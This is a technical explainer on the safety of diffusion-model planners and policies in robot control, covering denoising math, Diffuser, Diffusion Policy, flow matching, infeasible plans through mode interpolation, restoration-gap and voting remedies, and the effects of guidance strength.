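# Safety of diffusion models as planners and policies in control

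## What are diffusion planners and policies, and what does safety mean for them?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new examples resembling its training data. It starts from random numbers and removes noise in small steps until it has produced an image, a sound or, in robotics, a motion. Most early work concerned images, but since 2022 researchers have also used diffusion models to move robot arms, legged robots and cars, in two main forms. A *diffusion planner* generates a whole future trajectory of states, or of states and actions, and the robot usually carries out only the beginning of it before planning again. A *diffusion policy* generates the next action, or a short sequence of actions, directly from the current sensor readings.

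Diffusion planners and policies both imitate recorded behaviour. Their basic training does not represent walls, motor limits or people who might get hurt, so most of what engineers can claim about the safety of these systems depends on what they add to that training.

### Control and the conventional policy

Control means choosing actions based on states. At time $t$, a robot is in a state $s_t$, for example the positions and velocities of its joints. A controller picks an action $a_t$, for example a set of motor torques, and physics determines the next state $s_{t+1}$. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. Reinforcement learning (RL) assigns a reward $r$ to each step and searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1.

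Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, summarise the standard method. An algorithm learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Training shrinks the squared gap between the two sides of

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that followed. When actions are continuous, a second network learns to output the action with the highest $Q$. That second network is a *conventional RL policy*: it maps a state to an action, or to a simple distribution over actions, in one network evaluation.

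Robots often cannot learn by trial and error because their errors cause damage. Offline RL therefore learns from a fixed dataset recorded by human operators or an earlier controller. However, $Q$ assigns a value to every action, including actions nobody tried, and the dataset cannot correct it when it overestimates those. If nothing limits this effect, the policy drifts towards the overestimated actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) limit it in different ways. Diffusion models address the same problem by learning to reproduce the recorded behaviour, and are steered towards good behaviour only during generation.

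### Adding noise and removing it

Let $x_0$ be a clean example from the dataset, whether a trajectory or a few actions. The designer chooses $K$ noise levels with small variances $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_K$, and writes $\alpha_k = 1-\beta_k$ and $\bar\alpha_k = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_k$. In the notation of Wolf, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion models for robotic manipulation*, the forward process then mixes the example with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

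$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,I).$$

As $k$ grows the example fades, and at $k=K$ almost nothing but noise remains. For each training example the algorithm draws a random $k$ and a random $\epsilon$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to recover the noise from the mixture:

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb E_{k,x_0,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)\big\|^2 .$$

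Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise $x_K$, and each *denoising step* computes

$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(x_k - \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)\right) + \sigma_k z,$$

where $z$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_k$ sets its size. Up to a negative factor, the predicted noise is the gradient of the log-probability of $x_k$, so every step nudges the sample towards regions where the training data are denser. Guidance, described below, works by adding a second gradient to this one.

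The loss weights all the numbers in a plan equally. A trajectory that clears a table edge by two centimetres and one that overlaps it by two centimetres differ very little in squared error, but the second causes a collision. The network can learn to avoid the edge only from the demonstrations, and only as precisely as it fits them.

Each denoising step requires a network evaluation, whereas a conventional RL policy needs only one evaluation per action. Most manipulation systems therefore use DDIM, a deterministic variant of the reverse process that takes fewer steps and keeps the same training. Wolf and colleagues report that DDIM outperforms the original sampler with 10 to 100 steps.

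Diffusion planners and policies involve two kinds of time. *Diffusion time*, indexed by $k$, counts denoising steps, while *execution time*, indexed by $t$, counts steps of the robot's motion. A partially denoised plan $x_k$ exists only in the computer's memory and does not describe where the robot will be. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) already distinguished the two indices in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, and the distinction matters for safety. Ku and Lyu (2026) point out in *PC-Diffuser* that some methods guarantee that successive denoising iterates remain in a safe set. That guarantee covers the denoising steps, not the vehicle's motion over execution time.

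### Diffuser

The planner that Janner and colleagues built, Diffuser, was a response to a known trouble with learned simulators. If an engineer trains a network to predict physics and then lets an optimiser search for the best plan inside it, the optimiser tends to find the places where the network is wrong. Diffuser removes the separate optimiser and makes planning nearly the same operation as sampling. It represents a trajectory as an array with one column per moment of execution time,

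$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \cdots & s_T \\ a_0 & a_1 & \cdots & a_T \end{bmatrix},$$

and denoises all the columns together. Within one denoising step each column depends only on its neighbours in time. Over many steps the local agreements spread, and the plan becomes coherent from end to end.

A separate network $\mathcal J$, the return model, learns to predict the total reward of a noisy trajectory. Control then proceeds as a loop:

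1. Read the current state $s$ and fill the whole array with noise.
2. For each $k$ from $K$ down to 1, compute the mean $\mu$ of the ordinary reverse step, shift it along the gradient of the return model, and sample $\tau_{k-1} \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu + \omega\Sigma_k\nabla\mathcal J(\mu),\ \Sigma_k\big)$, where $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of that step.
3. After every such step, overwrite the first state in the array with $s$, so that the plan starts where the robot is.
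4. When the array is clean, execute the first action, discard the rest and return to step 1.

The shift in step 2 is *guidance by a return model*, known as classifier guidance in the literature on images, and $\omega$ is the *guidance strength*. Diffuser uses this gradient shift to sample approximately from a distribution proportional to $p_\theta(\tau)\,h(\tau)$, where $p_\theta$ is the learned model of trajectories and $h(\tau)$ is the exponential of the summed rewards. Exact sampling is intractable, and the approximation holds when the reward varies smoothly.

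Because $h$ is the exponential of the reward, guidance can make unsafe plans less likely but cannot rule them out. If an engineer gives collisions a large negative reward, $h$ is small but still positive for a plan that goes through a wall. Such a reward is a penalty, which a high enough reward elsewhere can outweigh. A constraint is a condition that every state or action must meet, whatever the reward.

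Overwriting is stricter because the overwritten entry keeps exactly the value it was given. Janner and colleagues call it inpainting, after the technique for filling in missing parts of an image, and they also use it to fix the last state of a plan at a goal. But overwriting can only set an entry to a given value, so it can't enforce a constraint such as "at least ten centimetres from the table". The network also still generates the neighbouring columns, and the robot may not be able to perform the motion between them and the fixed one.

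Replanning from pure noise at every action is slow. Janner and colleagues sped it up by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising from there. On one simulated walking task, using a tenth of the usual denoising steps reduced performance only slightly.

### Decision Diffuser

Ajay and colleagues changed two things. Their planner, Decision Diffuser, denoises states only, because torque sequences are jerky and hard to model and because some tasks have discrete actions. Actions come from a separate *inverse dynamics* model, a network that takes two successive states and outputs the action that leads from one to the other:

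$$a_t = f_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

It learns from the same recordings as the planner. For any pair of states it returns some action, including pairs that no action connects.

The other change does away with the return model. During training the noise network receives a label $y$ along with each noisy trajectory, here the trajectory's return scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a random fraction of cases the algorithm replaces the label with a blank, $\varnothing$, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. Generation combines the two predictions:

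$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k) + \omega\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y,k) - \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big).$$

This is *classifier-free guidance*. At $\omega=0$ the label has no effect, and at $\omega=1$ the formula gives the network's prediction conditioned on the label. Above 1 it extrapolates beyond the network's learned predictions, and a later section covers how this affects plans. To aim for good behaviour, the planner sets $y=1$, the highest return on the scale. It also fixes the most recent observed states at the start of the plan and shrinks the random noise in each reverse step. It then executes one action and plans again. Labels can also represent things other than returns. Ajay and colleagues trained with labels for constraints too, which is relevant to whether data alone can teach safety limits.

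A diffusion planner is trained only to fit recorded data, so it has been argued to avoid the distribution shift of offline RL. This holds during training, but once the robot is moving, a small error or a push can carry it into states the recordings do not cover, and the planner then has to generate a plan from there.

### Diffusion Policy and action chunks

Diffusion Policy, with capitals, is the system that gave the class its name. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, dropped the prediction of future states altogether. Their network models the distribution of actions given observations, $p(A_t \mid O_t)$, where $O_t$ holds the latest camera images and $A_t$ is a sequence of future actions. An image encoder runs once per planning cycle, and its output enters every denoising step as a fixed input:

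$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\big(A_t^{k} - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^{k}, k) + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)\big).$$

Here the superscript is diffusion time, the subscript is execution time, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are schedule settings (this $\gamma$ is not the discount factor). The whole computation took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card with 10 denoising steps at run time.

The policy predicts a sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, and executes part of it before predicting again from new images. In Chi and colleagues' standard test, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and can go round the block on the left or the right. Human demonstrators do both. A policy that draws each action independently can pick left at one moment and right at the next, so the arm wavers between them. Chi and colleagues use chunks to keep the arm going to one side for a while.

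A diffusion policy that executes several actions before replanning reacts more slowly to changes than a conventional RL policy, which computes a new action from every new state. Chi and colleagues varied the number of actions executed before replanning and found that eight worked best on most tasks. Their real robot received ten commands per second from the policy, and at that rate eight actions would last 0.8 seconds.

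### Why the designs caught on

Diffuser (Janner et al., 2022) had its strongest early result on Maze2D, a set of simulated mazes in which a controller receives a reward only at the goal. On a scale where 100 is a reference expert, it averaged 119.5, against 47.0 for IQL, the best of the earlier methods compared. When the goal moved at random between episodes, Diffuser scored 129.4 and IQL 16.9. On simulated locomotion, Diffuser did about as well as earlier methods, averaging 77.5 against 77.6 for CQL and 77.0 for IQL. Decision Diffuser later scored 81.8, but the same table lists Diffuser at 75.3 rather than 77.5, so differences of a couple of points on this benchmark probably mean little.

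The mazes suited a planner because the reward was hundreds of steps away, and methods that learn values one step at a time struggle to propagate reward information that far back. But the score is limited evidence of safety. Janner and colleagues ran the maze plans open loop, meaning that the controller followed the sampled trajectory without replanning, in a simulator where nothing else moved. The reward was 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so the only penalty for touching a wall was lost time.

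Diffusion Policy (2023) improved on the best previous methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 manipulation tasks. On a physical version of the block-pushing task, it succeeded in 95% of trials, while the two rival methods succeeded in 20% and 0%. The rivals also learned by imitating demonstrations, so the comparison supports using diffusion within imitation learning but does not show how such a policy compares with one trained by RL.

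### Flow matching and present systems

Many newer systems use *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. Training draws a straight line from a noise sample $\epsilon$ to a demonstration $A$, picks a point $(1-u)\epsilon + uA$ on it with $u$ between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to predict the line's direction, $A-\epsilon$. Generation follows the predicted direction from noise to an action chunk in a handful of steps. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a robot model with 552 billion parameters that uses four steps. Wolf and colleagues warn that with so few steps, the solver averages over the field of directions, which can produce infeasible solutions. For example, if half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the obstacle.

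*ActionCache* (2026) describes flow-based designs as a prominent class of recent vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. One example is Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a model of about 5 billion parameters that folds laundry and operates an espresso machine. It generates a chunk of 50 actions in 5 denoising steps, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before switching to the next chunk. Most of its robots run at 50 actions a second, so each chunk controls the motion for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

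π0.7 can also use classifier-free guidance, with weights between 1.3 and 2.2. Its formula starts from the labelled prediction instead of the blank one, which makes those weights equal to an $\omega$ of 2.3 to 3.2 in Decision Diffuser's notation. Guidance strengths from different papers are not comparable until someone has checked the formula.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) generates a driving plan of 64 waypoints spaced 0.1 seconds apart, covering 6.4 seconds. Its flow-matching decoder outputs accelerations and curvatures, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions. In road tests, the full computation took 99 milliseconds. By the definitions above, Alpamayo-R1 is a diffusion planner and π0.7 is a diffusion policy, though the two use mostly the same methods.

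### Four meanings of "safe"

People who call a diffusion planner or policy safe may mean one of four things. The plan may be *feasible*, so that the machine can follow it given its dynamics and the obstacles around it. It may *meet stated constraints*, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance from an obstacle. It may lie *within the support* of the training distribution, the set of trajectories or actions that have non-negligible probability under that distribution. Or the executed motion may *cause no harm*, which is the everyday meaning of the word.

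A plan can have the other three properties and still cause harm. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a kettle across a kitchen table. When the network generates the plan, the motors can follow it, the path stays five centimetres clear of every object the cameras have registered, and the motion closely matches a hundred demonstrations. The arm is executing a chunk that lasts half a second, as π0.7's can, when somebody reaches for the sugar. A hand moving at one metre per second covers half a metre in that time, and the next camera image that can influence the motion arrives too late.

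The three properties can also fail to protect one at a time, for different reasons.

A plan is feasible if the machine can carry it out, but a feasible plan can still be unsafe. Ku and Lyu note that in rare traffic situations, a diffusion planner's output can be physically plausible yet lead to a collision. Alpamayo-R1 builds its plans from a vehicle model, so they obey that model's dynamics by construction, but in simulation they still led to close encounters with other road users. The paper reports 25% fewer of these than a baseline that predicts trajectories without reasoning about them.

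The safety that constraints provide depends heavily on where and when the software checks them. *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (Amiri, Didari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots moving among obstacles pass a check at eight sampled moments but collide between samples. Similarly, a drone 30 centimetres wide that flies at 10 metres per second and checks its position ten times a second moves a full metre between checks, so it can hit a lamp post between two positions that both pass. More frequent checks can fix this problem, but they don't help with obstacles that nobody listed or hazards that nobody wrote down as constraints, such as the boiling water in the kettle.

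If the training data contain unsafe behaviour, so does the model's support. Ai and colleagues deliberately trained π0.7 on failed episodes and clumsy demonstrations, labelled for quality and mistakes, and at run time they request quality 5 and no mistakes. This works well, but failures remain within the model's support, and the robot relies on the labels to avoid them. Flawless demonstrations don't guarantee safety either. They may include passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, but a system that replans halfway may switch between the two, executing the first half of one path and the second half of the other.

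Avoiding harm does not always require meeting all three aims. When a child runs into the road, the right response may be to brake harder than any driver in the dataset did, which is off-support. The aims can therefore conflict. A correction that enforces a distance constraint can push a plan away from the behaviour the model learned, and Ku and Lyu observe that large shifts of this kind degrade driving and can be unsafe. Their design therefore tries to certify the motion the vehicle will execute, respect the vehicle's dynamics, and change the learned plan as little as possible.

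Whether a robot causes harm when it acts also depends on parts outside the diffusion model, including the cameras, the low-level controller that tracks the plan, and whatever stops the robot when a person comes near. Google DeepMind (2026) uses Gemini Robotics ER 2 for the last of these. This reasoning model works alongside the model that generates the actions, detects people nearby, and can stop the robot.

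All of this also applies to conventional RL policies, except that a conventional policy outputs a single action. There is no plan to assess for feasibility, and a safety check can inspect only the next action. A diffusion policy outputs a fraction of a second of planned motion, and a diffusion planner may output several seconds. The longer output helps a safety check only if the machine can follow the generated motion.

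## Why do they produce plans that cannot be carried out?

Diffusion planners sometimes generate motions that no machine could follow, even when no return model guides the plan towards a reward. Diffuser plans maze routes this way, using only a fixed start and goal. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) shows 64 of these routes, 5 of which pass through a wall. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) shows Diffuser plans for stacking blocks, also made without a return model. In some, the arm suddenly jumps away from its starting pose or grips a block that lies underneath others.

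### Joining pieces that do not fit

Janner and colleagues present Diffuser's ability to join pieces of different trajectories as one of its strengths. They trained it only on straight trajectories, and it generated V-shaped ones by switching from one line to another where the two crossed. It can do this because each denoising step adjusts each part of a trajectory using only the parts close to it in time. The network therefore learns much more about which short stretches of motion are plausible than about which whole trajectories are.

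This works at a crossing, because both lines pass through the same point, but it can fail in a maze. A Maze2D state is four numbers giving position and velocity, and nothing in the array represents the walls. The model can learn about a wall only from the absence of recorded motion across it. If a thin wall separates two parallel corridors, a stretch of path in either corridor resembles the training data, and the ends of the two stretches may be very close together. A step across the wall then differs little in coordinates from a legal step along the corridor. Fixing the start and goal makes this worse. The plan has to get from one to the other in a set number of columns, so if the denoising steps have settled on corridors that don't connect, the mismatch has to appear somewhere in the middle.

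Whether the V-shaped path is feasible depends on the machine. A slow wheeled robot can turn on the spot, but a heavy vehicle that reaches the crossing at speed cannot.

The problem has persisted since Diffuser. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) explicitly bases its planner on joining trajectory segments, and its appendix still has a section on infeasible generated plans.

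### Smoothing between modes

A different cause applies when the demonstrations fall into separate groups, or modes. Suppose demonstrators pass a pillar half a metre to the left of its centre or half a metre to the right, equally often. Let $x$ be the sideways position of the path at the pillar, $m = 0.5$ metres the distance of each group from the centre, and $\sigma = 0.05$ metres the spread within a group. The gradient of the log-probability, called the *score*, is then

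$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(m\tanh\frac{mx}{\sigma^2} - x\right).$$

It pushes the sample hard to the left just left of the centre, and hard to the right just right of it. About three quarters of this switch happens within 5 millimetres of the centre line. Neural networks fit gradual changes more easily than abrupt ones. If the network spreads the switch over 20 centimetres, the push near the centre is weak, and a sample there in the last denoising steps may stay inside the pillar.

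*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this effect for toy distributions and images, not for control. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, drew 100 million samples, and found some in the empty regions between the clusters. Those samples disappeared when they replaced the learned score with the true one, which is good evidence that smoothing caused them. More training data and more denoising steps made them rarer. A model trained on photographs of hands produced hands with extra or missing fingers, which the researchers attribute to the same effect.

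Soh and Lim (2026) prove in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* that some such failures are unavoidable in control. Deterministic samplers such as DDIM and flow matching use a continuous map to turn a noise vector into an action. If one noise vector leads to "left" and another to "right", moving gradually from the first vector to the second must pass through actions in between. When those actions are forbidden, a whole region of noise vectors leads to them, so the sampler has a nonzero probability of producing a forbidden action.

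How far above depends on how steep the map is. Let the forbidden gap be $2W$ wide, and let the action change by at most $L$ per unit of noise. For two equally likely modes, Soh and Lim's general bound reduces to

$$P(\text{forbidden}) \ge 2\Phi(W/L) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep the probability down to 0.1% with a gap one metre wide, the path has to shift at a rate of about 400 metres per unit of noise where it switches sides. More data can't remove this trade-off. A policy can escape it by dropping a mode, or by making a discrete choice between left and right before generating the motion.

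*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off in simulated navigation around obstacles. A flow-matching policy received one image and generated all 60 steps without replanning. On tasks with two and four routes, it succeeded in 100% and 99% of trials, with almost no invalid output between the routes. On two tasks with 16 routes, the measured share of invalid output between routes was 0.46 and 0.55, and success fell to 47% and 41%. The map was much less steep on these two tasks, as the theory would suggest. A policy trained by plain regression, which outputs a single prediction, averaged the routes and failed every trial on all four tasks.

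It is less clear how often this happens on real robots. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes in five common simulation benchmarks and got between 1.0 and 1.2, even for the block-pushing task that made Diffusion Policy known for handling several modes. When demonstrators nearly always do the same thing, a policy has little opportunity to blend different modes. Some policies also lose modes without anyone intending it. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that all 10 ordinary diffusion policies trained on balanced demonstrations settled on a single mode, which varied with the random seed. Such a policy avoids the unworkable plans between modes, but a robot that has only learned to go left is stuck when something blocks the left.

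Soh and Lim describe another cause, which does not require separate modes. In contact tasks such as putting a peg in a hole, the valid actions form a thin sheet or tube in the space of all actions. If actions must be precise in two directions, then when the tolerance is halved, the policy must concentrate probability four times as densely around the valid actions to keep the same success rate. Iterative denoising helps because each step can do part of this concentration. In their bound, the minimum number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

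This evidence doesn't show whether joining or smoothing caused Diffuser to plan paths through walls, because neither Feng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two.

### Rare failures over many replans

A planner that is nearly always right can still fail often, because it plans so many times. Diffuser replans after every action in locomotion, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps. If each plan independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad plan in an episode is

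$$1 - (1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

To bring that down to 1%, the chance per plan would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

But successive plans are not independent. They start from nearly the same state, so when one state is hard for the network, the next few tend to be hard too. Warm starting, Diffuser's shortcut of reusing the previous plan, makes the plans more dependent on each other. Suppose each block of 10 consecutive plans is either all good or all bad. The chance of at least one bad plan in 1,000 then drops to about 9.5%. The expected number of bad plans is still one, so failures are rarer but longer. That is probably worse for the robot. A single bad plan contributes only one action before the next plan replaces it, and if it crosses a wall 200 steps ahead, that crossing may be gone before the robot gets there. Ten bad plans in a row can take the robot into the wall.

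Soh and Lim's version of the calculation multiplies conditional probabilities, so it doesn't treat the steps as independent. Each probability is the chance that the next action is valid and keeps the goal within reach, given that every earlier action was valid and did the same. If that chance is at most 0.999 even in the most favourable state, the probability that 1,000 steps all succeed is at most 37%. The result assumes fresh noise at every step, so it doesn't cover warm starting.

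A conventional RL policy with a deterministic output can be just as wrong as a diffusion model, but its errors don't come from unlucky noise draws. It makes the same error every time it is in the same state, so the error is easier to reproduce and find.

### The restoration gap

Lee and colleagues propose a way to recognise bad plans without a list of what counts as bad. They add noise to a finished plan $\tau$, let the diffusion model denoise it, and measure how far the plan has moved. The *restoration gap* is the average distance over several random noise draws $\epsilon$:

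$$\text{gap}(\tau) = \mathbb E_\epsilon\,\big\|\tau - \text{restore}(\tau + \sigma\epsilon)\big\|_2 .$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. They use a high level, 0.9 on a time scale where 1 is the end of the noising process, and average over 10 draws in the mazes. Denoising should return an ordinary plan to roughly where it was, but pull a plan with an impossible transition towards something more familiar. A plan counts as infeasible if its gap exceeds a threshold $b$.

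Lee and colleagues prove that this test can have low error rates, under a strong condition. Let $d$ be the number of entries in the plan. The length of the learned score must be at most $C$ on every normal plan and at least $C+\Delta$ on every infeasible one, with

$$\Delta \ge \frac{2(\sqrt d + R)}{\sigma}, \qquad R = \sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)} + 2\log(1/\delta)} .$$

Setting $b = \sigma(C\sigma + \sqrt d + R)$ then keeps both false alarms and missed detections at or below $2\delta$. (The proposition as stated also allows any larger $b$, but the proof doesn't support that, since a high enough threshold would miss every bad plan.)

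The result depends mostly on its condition, which requires the learned score to already separate feasible from infeasible plans, with no exceptions. The proof uses nothing about walls or motors. The required separation grows with the length of the plan. A plan for the largest maze has 384 steps of six numbers each, and for $\delta = 0.01$ the formula requires $\Delta$ to be at least $196/\sigma$.

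To improve plans as well as judge them, Lee and colleagues train a second network, the gap predictor $\mathcal G$, on 500,000 generated plans, which take 30 to 50 hours to generate on one graphics card. Their method, restoration gap guidance (RGG), replaces the return gradient $\nabla\mathcal J$ with $\nabla\mathcal J - \beta\nabla\mathcal G$ during denoising, so that each step also moves the plan towards a smaller predicted gap. Because guidance can favour plans whose gap the predictor underestimates, a variant called RGG+ also penalises plans in which a few transitions dominate the prediction.

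In the largest maze, Diffuser scored 123.5, RGG 135.4 and RGG+ 143.9. Guidance by a network trained to tell real plans from generated ones reached only 127.0, so the gap seems to carry useful information. However, these scores measure task performance and don't count infeasible plans. The only direct evidence that the gap detects infeasibility comes from Maze2D, where Lee and colleagues labelled plans by whether they crossed a wall and found larger gaps for those that did. They acknowledge that this analysis is "confined to a relatively simple task" and leave harder ones, such as block stacking, to future work.

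### The trajectory aggregation tree

Feng and colleagues rely on voting instead. Their trajectory aggregation tree needs no further training and works as follows:

1. The planner generates a plan, which enters a tree whose root is the robot's current state.
2. At each depth, the algorithm compares the plan's next state with the states already there. If one is similar enough, the two merge, and the merged node gains weight and takes the weighted average of its members.
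3. Where nothing matches, the rest of the plan becomes a new branch.
4. The robot acts on the heaviest node directly below the root. That node becomes the new root, and the algorithm discards the other branches.

Earlier plans therefore still influence the robot's choices after it has moved. A plan that jumps through a wall tends to end up on a branch that few or no other plans share.

Feng and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that the tree picks a bad state. If each of $n$ plans is bad independently with probability $\varepsilon < 0.5$, this chance falls towards zero as $n$ grows. The formula is a normal approximation to the chance that most of the plans are bad, and its result is too low when bad plans are rare. With 10 plans and $\varepsilon = 5/64$, it gives about 3 in 10 million, while the exact chance of six or more bad plans is about 4 in 100,000. The independence assumption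 is probably the bigger weakness. Feng and colleagues justify it by the independent noise behind each plan, but plans from one network in one state share that network's errors, and if most of them make the same error, the vote selects it.

Both remedies raise scores by similar amounts:

| Task (average score) | Diffuser → RGG → RGG+ (Lee and colleagues) | Diffuser → with tree (Feng and colleagues) |
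|---|---|---|
| Mazes, fixed goal | 120.6 → 125.3 → 128.5 | 119.5 → 126.2 |
| Mazes, random goal | 133.1 → 135.5 → 136.4 | 129.4 → 136.2 |
| Locomotion | 75.3 → 81.2 → 81.6 | 77.5 → 81.3 |
| Block stacking | 48.8 → 58.2 → 61.0 | 51.4 → 60.2 |

The table can't be used to rank the methods because the two papers have different starting scores, and their block-stacking averages cover two tasks in one and three in the other. Feng and colleagues also added the tree to RGG on locomotion, where the average rose from 81.2 to 84.0, which suggests the two methods catch partly different errors. The tree also works with rougher plans. On one locomotion task, cutting the denoising steps from 20 to 6 reduced planning time from 1.68 to 0.55 seconds per action, and the score stayed above plain Diffuser's, but with 4 steps it fell below. The next section covers maze tests of LoMAP, a later method that projects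 plans back towards recorded data.

### Feasible, or only typical?

Aithal and colleagues call a sample a hallucination if it has negligible probability under the data distribution. Soh and Lim use the word for an action that would violate physical or environmental constraints if a robot executed it. Diffuser's V-shaped path is a hallucination by the first definition, but a robot that can make the turn could follow it.

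The restoration gap is much closer to a measure of how typical a plan is. Its only inputs are the plan, random noise and the learned network. If someone puts a box in a corridor that was empty in all the recordings, a plan that runs through the box has the same gap as before. The gap can also stay small when the network itself is wrong. If smoothing has left some probability on paths through the pillar, denoising may return such a path to roughly where it was.

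The test could also reject good plans. With so much noise, a path that passes the pillar on the left might be denoised into one that passes on the right, which gives a large gap even though both paths are fine. An emergency swerve that no demonstrator needed would probably score badly too. The aggregation tree has a similar bias, since it favours whatever most of the plans agree on.

The difference between typical and feasible plans is hard to see in Maze2D. The two nearly coincide there because the walls never move and the recordings come from a controller that travelled between randomly chosen locations. Detecting the box in the corridor requires checking the plan against the current state of the world, for example with a collision test on an up-to-date map.

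## What happens when guidance is made stronger?

An engineer can strengthen guidance at run time, without retraining, by increasing one number, the guidance strength $\omega$. In theory, a larger $\omega$ only makes the planner imitate a narrower range of the recorded behaviour, but in practice it can also move plans away from everything in the recordings.

### Reweighting and shifting

Let $p(\tau)$ be the distribution of recorded trajectories and $\mathcal J(\tau)$ the return of a trajectory. Guidance by a return model aims to sample from

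$$p_\omega(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,\exp\big(\omega \mathcal J(\tau)\big).$$

Guidance reweights each trajectory's probability by an exponential of its return. The exponential is finite for any finite return, so a trajectory that had zero probability before the reweighting still has zero probability after it. Stronger guidance only concentrates the samples on the best recorded trajectories.

Suppose the data consist of two numbers, $-1$ and $+1$, in equal shares, and the return is $\mathcal J(x)=x$. At guidance strength $\omega=2$, the reweighted probability of $+1$ is $e^2/(e^2+e^{-2})$, or about 98%. At $\omega=10$ it is practically 1. Every sample is still either $-1$ or $+1$, however strong the guidance is.

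A single Gaussian fitted to the same data has mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying its density by $\exp(\omega x)$ gives another Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $\omega$. At $\omega=2$ the samples centre on 2, where there are no data, and the centre keeps moving as $\omega$ grows.

A diffusion model fits the data far better than a single Gaussian does, but it still blurs them a little. If it spreads each of the two points into a narrow Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, reweighting moves the right-hand peak from $1$ to $1+\omega\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the shift is 0.02 at $\omega=2$ and 0.5 at $\omega=50$. A guidance strength that is harmless when $\sigma$ is small can therefore be harmful when it is larger. Diffuser's gradient shift, $\omega\Sigma_k\nabla\mathcal J$, has the same form because guidance reweights a Gaussian at each reverse step.

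### Why guidance drifts in practice

Real planners have further sources of error, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different repairs.

One is that the return model learns the wrong average. For a noisy plan $\tau_k$, exact guidance requires the gradient of

$$\log \mathbb E\big[\exp(\omega\mathcal J(\tau_0)) \,\big|\, \tau_k\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the clean plans $\tau_0$ that could lie behind $\tau_k$. Diffuser instead trains its return model by squared error, and the best answer under squared error is the plain average $\mathbb E[\mathcal J(\tau_0)\mid\tau_k]$, whose gradient Diffuser multiplies by $\omega$. Jensen's inequality guarantees that $\omega$ times the plain average is never larger than the exact quantity. But the sampler uses gradients, and their error can go either way.

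The two-point example shows this. Let $a$ be half the log-odds that a noisy $x$ came from $+1$. Measured per unit of $a$, the exact push towards $+1$ is $\tanh(a+\omega)-\tanh(a)$, and the approximate push is $\omega(1-\tanh^2 a)$. Take $\omega=2$. For an undecided sample ($a=0$), the exact push is 0.96 and the approximate push is 2. For a sample that is 98% likely to have come from $-1$ ($a=-2$), the exact push is still 0.96, but the approximate push is only 0.14. So the approximation pushes undecided samples too hard and barely moves the ones that most need redirecting. If the network's score were exact, though, the last denoising steps would still pull every sample onto $-1$ or $+1$. In this example, the wrong average changes how often each point comes up, but it takes some other error to move a sample off the data.

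One effect of stronger guidance is that the return model extrapolates. The model learns only from noisy versions of recorded trajectories, and training doesn't constrain its output elsewhere. Its gradient may therefore lead to trajectories whose predicted return is high only because the data contains nothing similar to correct the prediction. Conventional offline RL has the same problem with overestimated actions, but during training rather than at run time.

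The learned score has the same weakness. It is meant to pull a plan back towards the data, but strong guidance pushes the plan into regions that were rare in the training data, where the score is least reliable. The errors can then compound, because the next denoising step evaluates both networks at the displaced plan.

Classifier-free guidance has no return model, but an engineer can choose a label that the data don't support. If Decision Diffuser is conditioned on its usual $y=1$ in a state where the best recorded continuation earned 0.6, the training data contain no example of what it has to generate. Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that classifier-free guidance often generalises badly when the label differs from those in training. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision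 Making?*, add that the return still available changes as a task goes on, while the target stays fixed.

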